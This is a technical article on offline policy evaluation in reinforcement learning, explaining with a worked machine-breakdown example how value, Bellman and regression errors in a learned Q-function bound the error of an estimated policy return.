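# How errors in a learned Q-function affect offline estimates of a policy's performance

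## What is a learned critic asked to do when a policy is evaluated from logged data?

In reinforcement learning, offline policy evaluation means using only data logged under one policy, or decision rule, to estimate how well another would perform. The policy being evaluated is the target policy, written π, and the one that produced the data is the behaviour policy. Many papers call this problem off-policy evaluation.

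In a common approach, the analyst fits a function to the records to predict the long-run reward that follows each action in each situation, then averages those predictions over the situations in which π would start. The fitted function is called a learned Q-function, or critic, and its errors in those starting situations directly affect the estimate.

### Why evaluate from a log

People need such estimates when running the policy is dangerous or expensive, and medicine is the clearest case. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most reinforcement learning in healthcare works from past records because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable.

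Recommender systems have lower stakes per decision, but live tests are slow. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a streaming platform that scores candidate recommenders for one prominent slot on its home page, using historical logs before any live test. A live experiment can need millions of users and several weeks, and a bad candidate worsens the service for everyone in it. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) therefore describes evaluation as a funnel in which offline estimates narrow the candidates to a few that reach real users.

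Testing a policy on a real robot is laborious, because each trial may require someone to set up the scene, reset it, recover from failures and supervise the hardware. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE* that this work multiplies with every new candidate policy.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry to evaluate a treatment policy that an algorithm had learned from those records. The study covered two decision points (the acute phase and discharge) and six drug strategies, with a reward based mainly on how well the patient was functioning three months later. A critic-based estimate put the policy ahead of the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), where the final reward runs from −1.3 for death to 0.1 for a full recovery. When Rhee subtracted from the reward whatever the patient's condition on admission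 already predicted, the lead fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132).

This is a preprint by one company researcher on one registry, so it settles little about stroke drugs, but it does illustrate a problem that lies outside the critic. A critic estimates the expected sum of the logged rewards. If those rewards mostly reflect how ill patients were on arrival, even a perfect estimate is a poor measure of how well the policy treats them. From here on, we treat the rewards as correct and use "error" to mean the difference between the critic's estimate and the true value under those rewards.

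### How this differs from testing a classifier

Testing an image classifier is easy by comparison. The tester sets aside labelled pictures, runs the classifier on them and counts mistakes. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, start from the standard guarantee for this procedure. With n independent held-out examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

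|measured error rate − true error rate| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014, so the measured rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The formula holds however the classifier works, because the classifier's outputs don't change what the pictures show.

A log of decisions records only what followed the actions that the behaviour policy took. Where the evaluated policy π would have acted differently, the log doesn't show the outcome of π's choice, and the rest of the recorded episode follows a path that π might never have entered. The log also has no labels for the critic, because the right answer for a given action is the average total reward when π makes every later decision, and nobody ran π. A fitted Q-function's error therefore cannot be measured directly on held-out data, which van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026)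 treat as a central difficulty of the field in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*.

How closely a policy reproduces the recorded actions may be a poor predictor of how well it performs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a test of six versions of a robot policy on three kinds of task. Low error in reproducing actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (average r = 0.308), while success in a simulator that resembled the real scene correlated with it at 0.924. Six versions is a small sample, but the result fits a distinction Zhao draws for clinical models, between staying accurate on a new population and staying accurate on the states that arise once the new policy has changed the actions.

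Reweighting whole recorded episodes by how likely π was to produce them restores the parallel with classifiers. The main reason for learning a critic instead is that the amount of data reweighting needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Jiang and Xie show.

### The decision process, and a machine that breaks

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a distribution d₀ of start states. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

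The example used throughout is a machine that is either working or broken. It starts out working and earns 1 for every step on which it is working. Under π, a working machine is still working at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise it breaks permanently and earns 0 from then on. We set γ = 0.9. The policy takes one fixed action in each state, so we can write values by state.

The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards when π runs from the start distribution:

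J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its face value. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 here. It works as a rough count of the steps that matter, and it also caps the return: a machine that never broke would earn exactly 10. The actual machine is still working at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ, and the discount weight is 0.9ᵗ as well, so step t contributes 0.81ᵗ and

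J(π) = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The true Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q^π is 5.26 when the machine is working and 0 when it is broken. Averaging Q^π over the start states and the actions π takes in them gives J(π).

The Bellman operator T^π takes any function f of states and actions and replaces each value by a one-step look ahead:

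(T^π f)(s,a) = E[ r + γ f(s′,π) ],

where s′ is the next state and f(s′,π) is the average of f over the actions π would take there. In words: the reward now, plus the discounted prediction for wherever the process lands. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. For the working machine the check is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5.26 + 0.1 × 0) = 5.26.

Occupancy, written d^π, is the discounted share of time that π spends at each state-action pair:

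d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(π is at (s,a) at step t).

If we run the policy and halt at each step with probability 1−γ, the occupancy of a state is the chance of halting there. For the machine it is 0.1/0.19 = 0.526 on working and 0.474 on broken, so almost half of the discounted time goes to a state that earns nothing. Multiplying the average reward under the occupancy by the effective horizon gives the return, 10 × 0.526 = 5.26. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) multiplies the return itself by 1−γ, which would make the machine's return 0.526. Formulas from different papers often differ by exactly this factor.

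### Reading the estimate off the critic

Given a critic f, the estimate of the return is

J_f(π) = the average of f(s,π) over start states s drawn from d₀.

Deng and colleagues' robot evaluator takes the initial camera images and sensor readings from the recorded episodes, queries the policy for the action it would take in each case, evaluates the critic at each observation-action pair, and averages the results, without moving the robot. The procedure assumes that the recorded starting situations resemble those the policy will meet in use. A mismatch adds an error that does not come from the critic.

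The machine always starts in the working state, so J_f(π) is f(working). A critic with f(working) = 6 overstates the return by 0.74. The prediction for a broken machine does not enter this average, but it affects the estimate indirectly during fitting, because the prediction for a working machine depends on the prediction for the next state.

This makes estimating the return less demanding than learning the whole Q-function, a distinction central to Huang and Jiang's *Beyond the Return* (2022). An accurate Q-function guarantees an accurate return estimate, but the return estimate can be accurate even when the Q-function is not. For example, if f(working) = 5.26 and f(broken) = 1, the return estimate is exactly right but the critic is wrong about broken machines. That error would matter to someone deciding whether to scrap a broken machine, but not to someone who only wants J(π).

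(A warning about vocabulary: van der Laan and colleagues use "critic" for a test function that detects violations of the Bellman equation. Here it always means the learned Q-function.)

### Value error, Bellman error and regression error

"The critic's error" can refer to three different quantities, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about the return.

Value error is f − Q^π, the difference between the estimated and true values at a state-action pair. Its average over start states and π's actions there is the error in the estimated return, so value error is what ultimately matters. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that it is often unmeasurable, because computing Q^π requires access to the underlying decision process.

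Bellman error is f − T^π f. It measures how far a critic's prediction disagrees with its own prediction one step later, and its definition makes no reference to the truth. The two are linked by an identity that Fujimoto and colleagues state:

Bellman error here = value error here − γ × (expected value error at the next step).

A critic with a consistent bias has a smaller Bellman error than one with scattered errors of the same size, because the subtraction between one step and the next cancels most of the bias. If a critic overstates every value by 1, its Bellman error is only 1 − γ = 0.1. If its errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, independently at each state-action pair, there is on average nothing to cancel, and the typical Bellman error is ten times larger.

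Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the most common way to learn a critic for this purpose, fits a sequence of functions f₀, f₁, f₂, …, each by regression onto the reward plus the discounted prediction of the previous function. Each step k has its own regression error, f_k − T^π f_{k−1}, which is the difference between the new function and its target. Fitted Q-iteration, which searches for the best policy rather than evaluating a given one, has the same kind of error with a slightly different operator. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) attributes the error in that setting to the amount of data, the quality of the optimization and the ability of the function class to represent the target.

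The machine example shows how far apart these can be. If FQE starts from f₀ = 0 and every regression is perfect, the estimate for the broken state stays at its correct value of 0, and the estimate for the working state changes as follows.

| Critic | f(working) | Regression error | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.00 | 0 | −0.81 | −4.26 |
| f₂ | 1.81 | 0 | −0.66 | −3.45 |
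| f₁₀ | 4.62 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

After one regression with no fitting error, the estimated return is 1, while the true return is 5.26. The estimate is too low because the regression target was still far from Q^π, and the procedure had not run long enough to include the later rewards.

Applied papers blur this distinction. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes FQE as minimizing the Bellman error, but its formula is a regression onto a target computed from the previous function. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* uses similar wording. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) does minimize the Bellman error on the data. It adjusts the predictions on both sides of the Bellman equation at once, whereas FQE holds the next-step prediction fixed and adjusts only the other side.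 The regression error and the Bellman error coincide only when successive functions stop changing, so that f_k equals f_{k−1}.

### The size of an error, and the worst case

Each of these errors is a function with a value at every state-action pair, so a statement such as "the error is at most 0.1" is meaningful only with a rule for turning the function into one number. Most work in this field uses one of two rules.

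The largest-error norm, written ‖g‖_∞, is the largest absolute value of g over all state-action pairs. A bound on it is a strong guarantee because it applies even to pairs that are missing from the logged data.

The root-mean-square norm under a distribution ν, written ‖g‖_{2,ν}, is the square root of the ν-weighted average of the squared error. It never exceeds the largest-error norm and can be much smaller, depending on ν. The critic that was right about working machines and wrong by 1 about broken ones has a largest value error of 1. Its root-mean-square error is √0.474 = 0.69 under π's occupancy, 0.1 in a log where only one record in a hundred shows a broken machine, and 0 in a log with no broken machines. Huang and Jiang argue that with finite data in a large state space, accuracy on average under some distribution is all one can hope for, so a claim that a critic is accurate has to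 specify the distribution.

A bound on either norm limits how large the error can be, but not where it occurs or which sign it has. The analysis assumes the adversarial error, meaning the error within the bound that makes the estimate least accurate. The term does not imply an attacker or tampering with the data.

Two critics for the machine can have the same largest Bellman error, 0.1, and very different errors in the return. One overstates the value of both states by 1. Its Bellman error is +0.1 in each state, and it gets the return wrong by 1. The other has f(working) = 5.32 and f(broken) = −1. Its Bellman errors are +0.1 and −0.1, and it gets the return wrong by only 0.05. Someone who knows only that the Bellman error is at most 0.1 cannot tell which critic they have, so a worst-case analysis reports the larger figure. That may be pessimistic about an ordinary fitted critic, whose errors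 need not all have the same sign, but the worst case can occur. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that for every decision process and policy there is some critic whose value error reaches the upper limit that its Bellman error allows.

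## If the critic's error is bounded, how wrong can the estimated return be?

How wrong the estimated return can be depends on whether the bound is on the critic's value error or its Bellman error. If the value error is at most ε, a standard result puts the estimated return within ε of the truth. If the Bellman error is at most ε, the standard bound allows the estimate to be off by as much as ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. The second bound is larger because value error is an amount of return, while Bellman error is an amount of reward per step, and the return adds up rewards over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps.

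### A bound on the value error

The error in the estimated return is the average value error over the start states and π's actions there. If every value error is at most ε in size, so is their average. This bound does not depend on the discount factor. A critic that overestimates every value by exactly ε reaches the bound, so a tighter one requires knowing more about the errors.

The bound is stricter than an accurate return estimate requires, because the estimate averages values only over start states and errors elsewhere don't affect it. Errors of opposite sign also cancel when there are many start states. If the critic is ε too high on half of them and ε too low on the other half, the estimated return is exactly right.

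Such a bound is hard to obtain because checking a value error requires knowing Q^π. Theorists can more easily show that an algorithm keeps the Bellman error small, but they must then convert that result into a statement about the return. Jiang and Xie do this in their analysis of Bellman residual minimization.

### The telescoping identity

Rearranging the earlier relation between Bellman error and value error shows that the value error at a state-action pair equals the Bellman error there plus γ times the expected value error at the next step. Let M be the largest magnitude of the value error over all pairs. If the magnitude of the Bellman error is at most ε everywhere, then M ≤ ε + γM, which gives the classical bound M ≤ ε/(1−γ). This bound holds at the start states, so the return estimate is also off by at most ε/(1−γ).

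That argument keeps only the largest error and throws away where the errors occur and what sign they have. An exact identity keeps both:

J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ].

In words, the error in the return is the effective horizon times the average Bellman error over the places where π spends its time. The proof takes a few lines. Write b for the Bellman error f − T^π f, and run π from the start distribution, so that it passes through the pairs (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁) and so on. At step t, the expected Bellman error is

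E[b(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[f(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[rₜ] − γE[f(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁)].

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up steps 0 to m. The last term at each step cancels the first term at the following step, and the sum collapses like a telescope:

Σₜ γᵗ E[b(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[f(s₀,a₀)] − Σₜ γᵗ E[rₜ] − γᵐ⁺¹ E[f(sₘ₊₁,aₘ₊₁)].

The first term on the right is J_f(π). As m grows, the sum of rewards approaches J(π), and the final term goes to zero because f is bounded. The left side is the discounted sum of Bellman errors along π's path. By the definition of occupancy, this sum equals the average Bellman error under d^π times 1/(1−γ), which completes the proof.

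A shorter proof uses a property of the occupancy that van der Laan and colleagues state. A draw from d^π is a start pair with probability 1−γ, and otherwise it is the pair that π reaches one step after another draw from d^π. Averaging f both ways gives

E_{d^π}[f] = (1−γ)J_f(π) + γE_{d^π}[f(s′,π)].

Subtracting E_{d^π}[r] = (1−γ)J(π) and rearranging yields the identity again.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call this a simple telescoping lemma and note that earlier work on off-policy evaluation had already used it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version for each state-action pair. In their version, the value error at a pair is 1/(1−γ) times the average Bellman error over the occupancy of π when it starts from that pair. *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic*, a 2026 paper on policy learning, writes the same fact as a series, in which the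 value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors at the state-action pairs π will visit.

The Bellman error b can be treated as an extra reward. Since f = T^π f + b, the critic f is the exact Q-function of a process identical to the real one except that its reward is r + b instead of r. The error in the estimated return is therefore the return π would collect from b alone. This holds however f was obtained, whether by training a neural network or by guessing.

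The machine example makes the weights visible. Over its discounted lifetime the machine spends 5.26 steps working and 4.74 steps broken.

| Where the Bellman error is ε | Value error, working | Value error, broken | Error in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working state only | 5.26ε | 0 | 5.26ε |
| Broken state only | 4.74ε | 10ε | 4.74ε |
| Both states | 10ε | 10ε | 10ε |

An error on the broken state alone affects the estimated return even though the machine never starts out broken. A phantom reward of ε per step makes a broken machine appear to be worth 10ε, and the predicted value of a working machine includes part of that 10ε because working machines can break. The fitted critics in the earlier table were all correct about the broken state, so by the identity their value error is 5.26 times their Bellman error in every row.

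### The worst case is a constant shift

The occupancy weights sum to 1, so Bellman errors of size at most ε also have an average of size at most ε. The average reaches ε or −ε only if the Bellman error has that same value at every pair π visits. By Fujimoto and colleagues' pair-by-pair version, the value errors at those pairs then all have size ε/(1−γ) and the same sign, so the critic that makes the estimated return most wrong equals Q^π plus or minus a constant at every pair π visits.

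Adding a constant c to Q^π everywhere shifts the estimated return by c but creates a Bellman error of only (1−γ)c, as in the earlier example of a critic that overstates every value by 1. Setting c = ε/(1−γ) therefore gives a Bellman error of exactly ε and a return that is wrong by ε/(1−γ). This works for every decision process and every policy, so no proof can remove the factor 1/(1−γ) from the bound.

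If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1−γ), so a Bellman error of 0.01 can shift the estimate by 1% of that maximum, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. The shift can be much larger relative to the possible return when rewards are rare. If a task gives a single reward of 1, on completion, no policy can have a return above 1. At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.01 per step could shift the estimate by 1, enough to make a policy that always fails look perfect.

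Errors with random signs do much less harm. Suppose the Bellman error at each pair is +ε or −ε, decided by an independent coin flip. Phantom bonuses and phantom penalties then offset each other along π's path, and the root-mean-square error in the return is

(ε/(1−γ)) × √( Σ d^π(s,a)² ).

If π divides its time equally among N state-action pairs, the typical error is ε/((1−γ)√N). With γ = 0.99 and N = 10,000, that is ε, a hundredth of the worst case. The reduction is much smaller for a policy that visits only a few pairs. The machine has two states, so half the time their errors have the same sign and the error in the estimated return is the full 10ε. The other half of the time the signs differ and it is 0.53ε.

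Whether a real critic's errors behave like coin flips is an empirical question, but there is reason to doubt it, because one regression produces all of the predictions and similar situations tend to receive similar errors. Still, the identity allows errors to cancel, and many analyses don't use this property. Xie and Jiang point out that earlier work often took absolute values before averaging, which is harmless for a method that minimizes squared errors but would ruin the analysis of one that estimates the signed average directly.

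### How loosely the two errors are tied

The conversion also runs in the other direction. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for the largest absolute errors over all state-action pairs,

max|b| / (1+γ) ≤ max|f − Q^π| ≤ max|b| / (1−γ).

The lower limit holds because the Bellman error equals the current value error minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. When these two value errors have opposite signs, their sizes add, so value errors of at most v can produce a Bellman error of up to (1+γ)v. If γ = 0.99 and the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

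The constant shift reaches the upper end of the range. To reach the lower end, Fujimoto and colleagues use two states that alternate forever, with a critic that is too high by 1/(1+γ) in one state and too low by the same amount in the other. The Bellman error then has magnitude 1 in both states.

The paper's main example compares two critics at γ = 0.99. One is Q^π + 100, and the other is Q^π plus or minus 1, with the sign chosen at random for each state-action pair. Both have an average absolute Bellman error of 1, but their value errors are 100 and 1. If the random errors are ±1.99, the second critic has about twice the Bellman error of the first but about a fiftieth of its value error.

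Both critics' Bellman errors cover every state-action pair, so collecting more records would not help anyone choose between the critics by the size of those errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues also state the two-sided bound for average absolute errors under π's occupancy, but the upper limit can fail in that form, as it does for the machine. If the critic's only Bellman error is ε on the broken state, its average Bellman error under the occupancy is 0.474ε, so the bound would permit an average value error of at most 4.74ε. The actual value errors are 4.74ε and 10ε, which average 7.23ε under the same occupancy. The proof assumes that starting a policy from its own occupancy distribution leaves that occupancy unchanged, which is false for a machine that wears out. The error in the return doesn't have this problem, because the telescoping identity limits it to at most the average absolute Bellman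 error under d^π, divided by 1−γ.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that errors near the bad end of the range can occur in practice. For each of five simulated robots, the researchers recorded a single run of 1,000 steps under the target policy and trained critics on it by BRM, FQE and Monte Carlo regression, which fits the critic to the rewards that followed each step. The log contained every transition that mattered. They then divided the average absolute value error by the average absolute Bellman error. Because the run ends and the averages weight its steps equally, the two-sided bound holds for these averages, so with γ = 0.99 the ratio must lie between about 0.5 and 100.

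| Simulated robot | BRM | FQE | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 56.9 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Hopper | 77.4 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 56.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| Ant | 38.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Humanoid | 37.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On HalfCheetah, the BRM critic had the smallest Bellman error of the three (0.41, against 2.76 for Monte Carlo) but the largest value error (23.39, against 2.75). Minimizing the Bellman error directly left errors that mostly shared a sign from one step to the next, which is close to the constant shift of the worst case. Each critic was trained on one short run, and the figures measure value errors along that run, not the error in J_f(π). They show that an ordinary training method can come within a factor of three of the worst case, but not how often that happens with larger logs.

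### The cost of converting twice

Someone who has a bound on the value error may still reach for a formula that takes a Bellman error, perhaps because the formula at hand is stated that way. A value error of at most ε guarantees a Bellman error of at most (1+γ)ε. Putting that into the bound for Bellman errors gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ ((1+γ)/(1−γ)) × ε.

At γ = 0.9 this is 19ε, and at γ = 0.99 it is 199ε. The correct answer was ε all along.

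The inflated figure is a valid upper limit, but no critic can come near it because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. Value errors of size ε produce a Bellman error of (1+γ)ε only if they flip sign from one step to the next. A Bellman error produces the largest possible error in the return only if the value errors all have the same sign.

Mistaking a bound on the critic's Bellman error for a bound on its value error is more dangerous than the reverse, because it makes the return estimate seem more accurate than it is. If the Bellman error is at most ε, the return estimate can be off by as much as 100ε at γ = 0.99. Anyone who claims that a critic is "accurate to ε" should therefore state which error ε bounds.

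### When a bounded value error still grows with the horizon

Even a bound on the value error can pick up the factor 1/(1−γ), depending on what the analyst does with the critic. Often people want to know how much better π is than the behaviour policy, which we write as π_b. One way to estimate the gain uses advantages. The advantage of an action is the amount by which taking it once, and then going back to π_b, beats following π_b from the start:

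A(s,a) = Q^{π_b}(s,a) − Q^{π_b}(s,π_b).

The performance-difference lemma gives the total gain as a sum of these advantages along π's path:

J(π) − J(π_b) = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^π}[ A(s,a) ].

*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma. It follows from the telescoping identity if we evaluate π with the function f(s,a) = Q^{π_b}(s,π_b), which is the value of the state under π_b regardless of the action. The average of f over start states is J(π_b), and its Bellman error under π is −A(s,a). Substituting both into the identity gives the lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it from scratch by the same step-by-step cancellation.

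This approach is attractive because Q^{π_b} should be easier to learn than Q^π, since the log records what happens under π_b. But the approach averages over the states that π visits, so the analyst also needs a simulator or some way to reweight the log.

If a critic with value error at most ε replaces Q^{π_b}, each estimated advantage can be wrong by up to 2ε, because it is the difference of two predictions. The lemma's discounted sum accumulates these errors along the whole path, so the estimated gain can be wrong by up to 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. If the analyst instead learned a separate critic for each policy, both with value error at most ε, and subtracted one estimated return from the other, the estimated gain would be wrong by at most 2ε.

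A constant shift, which is the worst case for a bounded Bellman error, does no harm here because it cancels within every advantage. The worst case here is a critic that overestimates the value of π's action and underestimates that of π_b's action in every state along the path. This can happen only where the two policies take different actions, because the errors cancel where they take the same one. If two deterministic policies differ for only 5% of π's discounted time, the limit on the error at γ = 0.99 drops from 200ε to 10ε.

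Suppose π runs the machine carefully, with the usual 0.9 chance of surviving each step, and π_b runs it carelessly, with a 0.8 chance. Both earn 1 per step while the machine works, and there are no actions to choose after it breaks. The careless policy's return is 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57, so the true gain is 5.26 − 3.57 = 1.69. One careful step has an advantage of 0.32, which adds up to the same 1.69 over 5.26 discounted working steps. If the critic overestimates the value of careful running by 0.1 and underestimates that of careless running by 0.1, the estimated advantage rises to 0.52 and the estimated gain to 2.74. Subtracting two start-state estimates, each off by at most 0.1, would have put the gain between 1.49 and 1.89.

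The same price appears in the theory of policy learning. In *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024), a term for error in the advantages enters the guarantee for each update divided by 1−γ. (The loss from acting greedily on a critic is a related matter with its own bound.)

### Critics computed from a learned model

Some analysts use the log to estimate a dynamics model, which consists of the rewards and transition probabilities, instead of fitting a Q-function directly. They then compute the exact Q-function of π in that model. This Q-function is also a critic, so its error follows from the same identity.

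Inside the model, this critic satisfies the Bellman equation perfectly. In the real process its Bellman error comes entirely from the model's mistakes:

b = (model's reward − true reward) + γ × (average next value under the model − average next value under the true probabilities).

Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and that for any state the model puts at most a share τ of the next-step probability on the wrong states. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share τ of the probability changes the average next value by at most τ/(1−γ). The Bellman error is therefore at most ε_R + γτ/(1−γ), and dividing by 1−γ gives

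|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γτ/(1−γ)².

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the lemma multiplies transition errors by the square of the effective horizon, while reward errors are less severe. A wrong transition matters more because it takes the policy to a state where every later reward may be wrong too, while a wrong reward adds error only once per visit.

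The square overstates the damage unless τ is small, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share τ of the probability at every step, forever. After enough steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and modelled state distributions still overlap. At least a share 1−τ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−τ)ᵗ of it remains. Their bound is

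|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−τ)).

With perfect rewards (ε_R = 0), the two bounds compare as follows.

| γ | Misplaced probability τ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

For very small τ the two bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr prove that the older lemma is the best possible bound that is linear in the model's errors. At τ = 0.05 the older lemma is useless, because it permits an error almost five times the largest possible return. Even under the sharper bound, when γ is 0.99, a model that gets just 1% of the next-step probability wrong can produce an estimate that is off by half the maximum return.

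Lobel and Parr show that their bound cannot be improved by constructing a case that reaches it, which is much like the machine example. Suppose the real machine never breaks, so that its return is 10, but the fitted model gives it a 10% chance of breaking at each step. The critic computed from that model gives a working machine a value of 5.26, which is too low by 4.74, exactly the limit in the table. The identity gives the same figure, because the critic's Bellman error in the real process is 5.26 − (1 + 0.9 × 5.26) = −0.474, and the effective horizon multiplies it by 10. The older lemma allowed for a Bellman error of 0.9 because it treated the misplaced 10% of probability as if it could remove the full 10 units of value. In a model where machines can break, a working machine is worth less than 10, so there is less value to remove.

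How the error grows with the horizon also depends on when the rewards arrive. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a single reward between 0 and 1 that arrives after H simulated steps. If each simulated step misplaces at most a share ε_sim of the probability, the final distribution is off by at most H × ε_sim, capped at 1, and the value error is at most that amount plus the error in scoring the final state. The bound grows linearly in H because there is only one reward. A model that predicts the final reward directly doesn't accumulate errors over steps, so its value error is just its prediction error. Direct prediction isn't necessarily more accurate, because that error may be large when the model has to learn from scratch what the simulator computes step by step.

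The telescoping argument also covers procedures between these two. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) proves an identity for any approximate Bellman operator applied H times in a row, including operators that correspond to no dynamics model. The error in the estimated return equals the discounted sum, along π's path, of the operator's error at each application. An FQE run of H regressions is one such procedure, and each regression's error is a term in the sum.

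## When does discounting shrink a critic's errors?

Discounting shrinks the effect of an error that lies many steps or regressions away from the estimate. It helps much less when the error recurs, because the discounted errors add up. At γ = 0.99, an error in a single FQE regression keeps 37% of its weight after 100 further regressions and 0.7% after 500, but an error of size ε in every one of 500 regressions can add up to about 99ε.

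### Errors from earlier regressions

Write e_k for the error of FQE's k-th regression, f_k − T^π f_{k−1}, and let f₀ = 0. Compare f_k with Q_k, the true expected discounted reward over k steps of π. Since Q_k = T^π Q_{k−1}, the difference f_k − Q_k equals e_k plus γ times the expected difference f_{k−1} − Q_{k−1} at the next step. Substituting repeatedly until f₀ and Q₀, which are both zero, gives the finite-horizon telescoping lemma that Jiang and Xie use for FQE:

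J_{f_K}(π) − J_K(π) = Σⱼ γʲ E_j[ e_{K−j} ], for j = 0 to K−1.

Here J_K(π) is the expected discounted reward from the first K steps, and E_j averages over the state-action pairs that π reaches at step j. The last regression's error counts in full, and an error made j iterations before the end carries weight γʲ. If every regression error is at most ε in size, the total is at most

ε(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = ε(1−γᴷ)/(1−γ).

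Stopping after K regressions also leaves out every reward after step K. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the discounted sum of the omitted rewards is at most γᴷR_max/(1−γ). The table uses γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Regressions K | Accumulated regression error, at most | Rewards left out, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.65 |
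| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

If ε is smaller than R_max, the sum falls as K increases, so stopping early doesn't improve this guarantee then. This assumes ε stays constant. With an unsuitable function class, the regression errors can grow until FQE diverges, despite the discount.

The weight γʲ is an upper limit on the effect of an old error, which also depends on which states π visits. Suppose one regression for the machine overstates the value of the working state by 1 and all the others are perfect. If the error occurs j iterations before the end, it raises the estimated return by 0.81ʲ, because the discount and the chance that the machine still works each contribute a factor of 0.9ʲ. If the error is in the broken state instead, the effect is 0.9ʲ(1 − 0.9ʲ). This is zero for the final regression, peaks at 0.25 for the regression seven iterations before the end, and is smaller for earlier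 regressions. An older error can therefore matter more than a recent one, since a wrong value in a later state takes some iterations to affect the prediction at the start.

### Why the errors tend to recur

There are ordinary reasons to expect a steady error in every regression. If the function class cannot represent the regression target, more data will not remove the resulting approximation error, and a similar error appears at the next iteration. Theorists call the largest such error the inherent Bellman error. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) notes that standard FQE bounds multiply it by 1/(1−γ). *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes the standard template as a per-iteration regression error amplified by the effective horizon.

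FQE also usually fits every regression to the same log, so the same unrepresentative records affect each one. Once the Q-function stops changing between iterations, the sum over iterations becomes the telescoping identity for the final critic, with its factor of 1/(1−γ).

The total error would be smaller if errors varied independently from one regression to the next. If each regression's contribution had mean zero and standard deviation ε, the total would have standard deviation ε/√(1−γ²), or 7.1ε at γ = 0.99. Giving each regression fresh data can bring the errors closer to independence. In *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning*, Luo, Gan and Cong (2026) do this in their theoretical analysis of a method for learning policies, splitting the recorded trajectories into equal groups, one for each iteration.

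Splitting the log leaves less data for each regression, though. At γ = 0.99, bringing the weight on the starting function below 1% takes 459 regressions. If a regression's error shrinks with the square root of its sample size, dividing the log into 459 parts makes each error about 21 times larger. The standard deviation of the total error is then about 21 × 7.1ε, or 152ε, where ε is the error from a regression on the whole log. Reusing the whole log gives a total of 100ε even if every regression makes the same error. By this rough calculation, splitting the log helps with the proof but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

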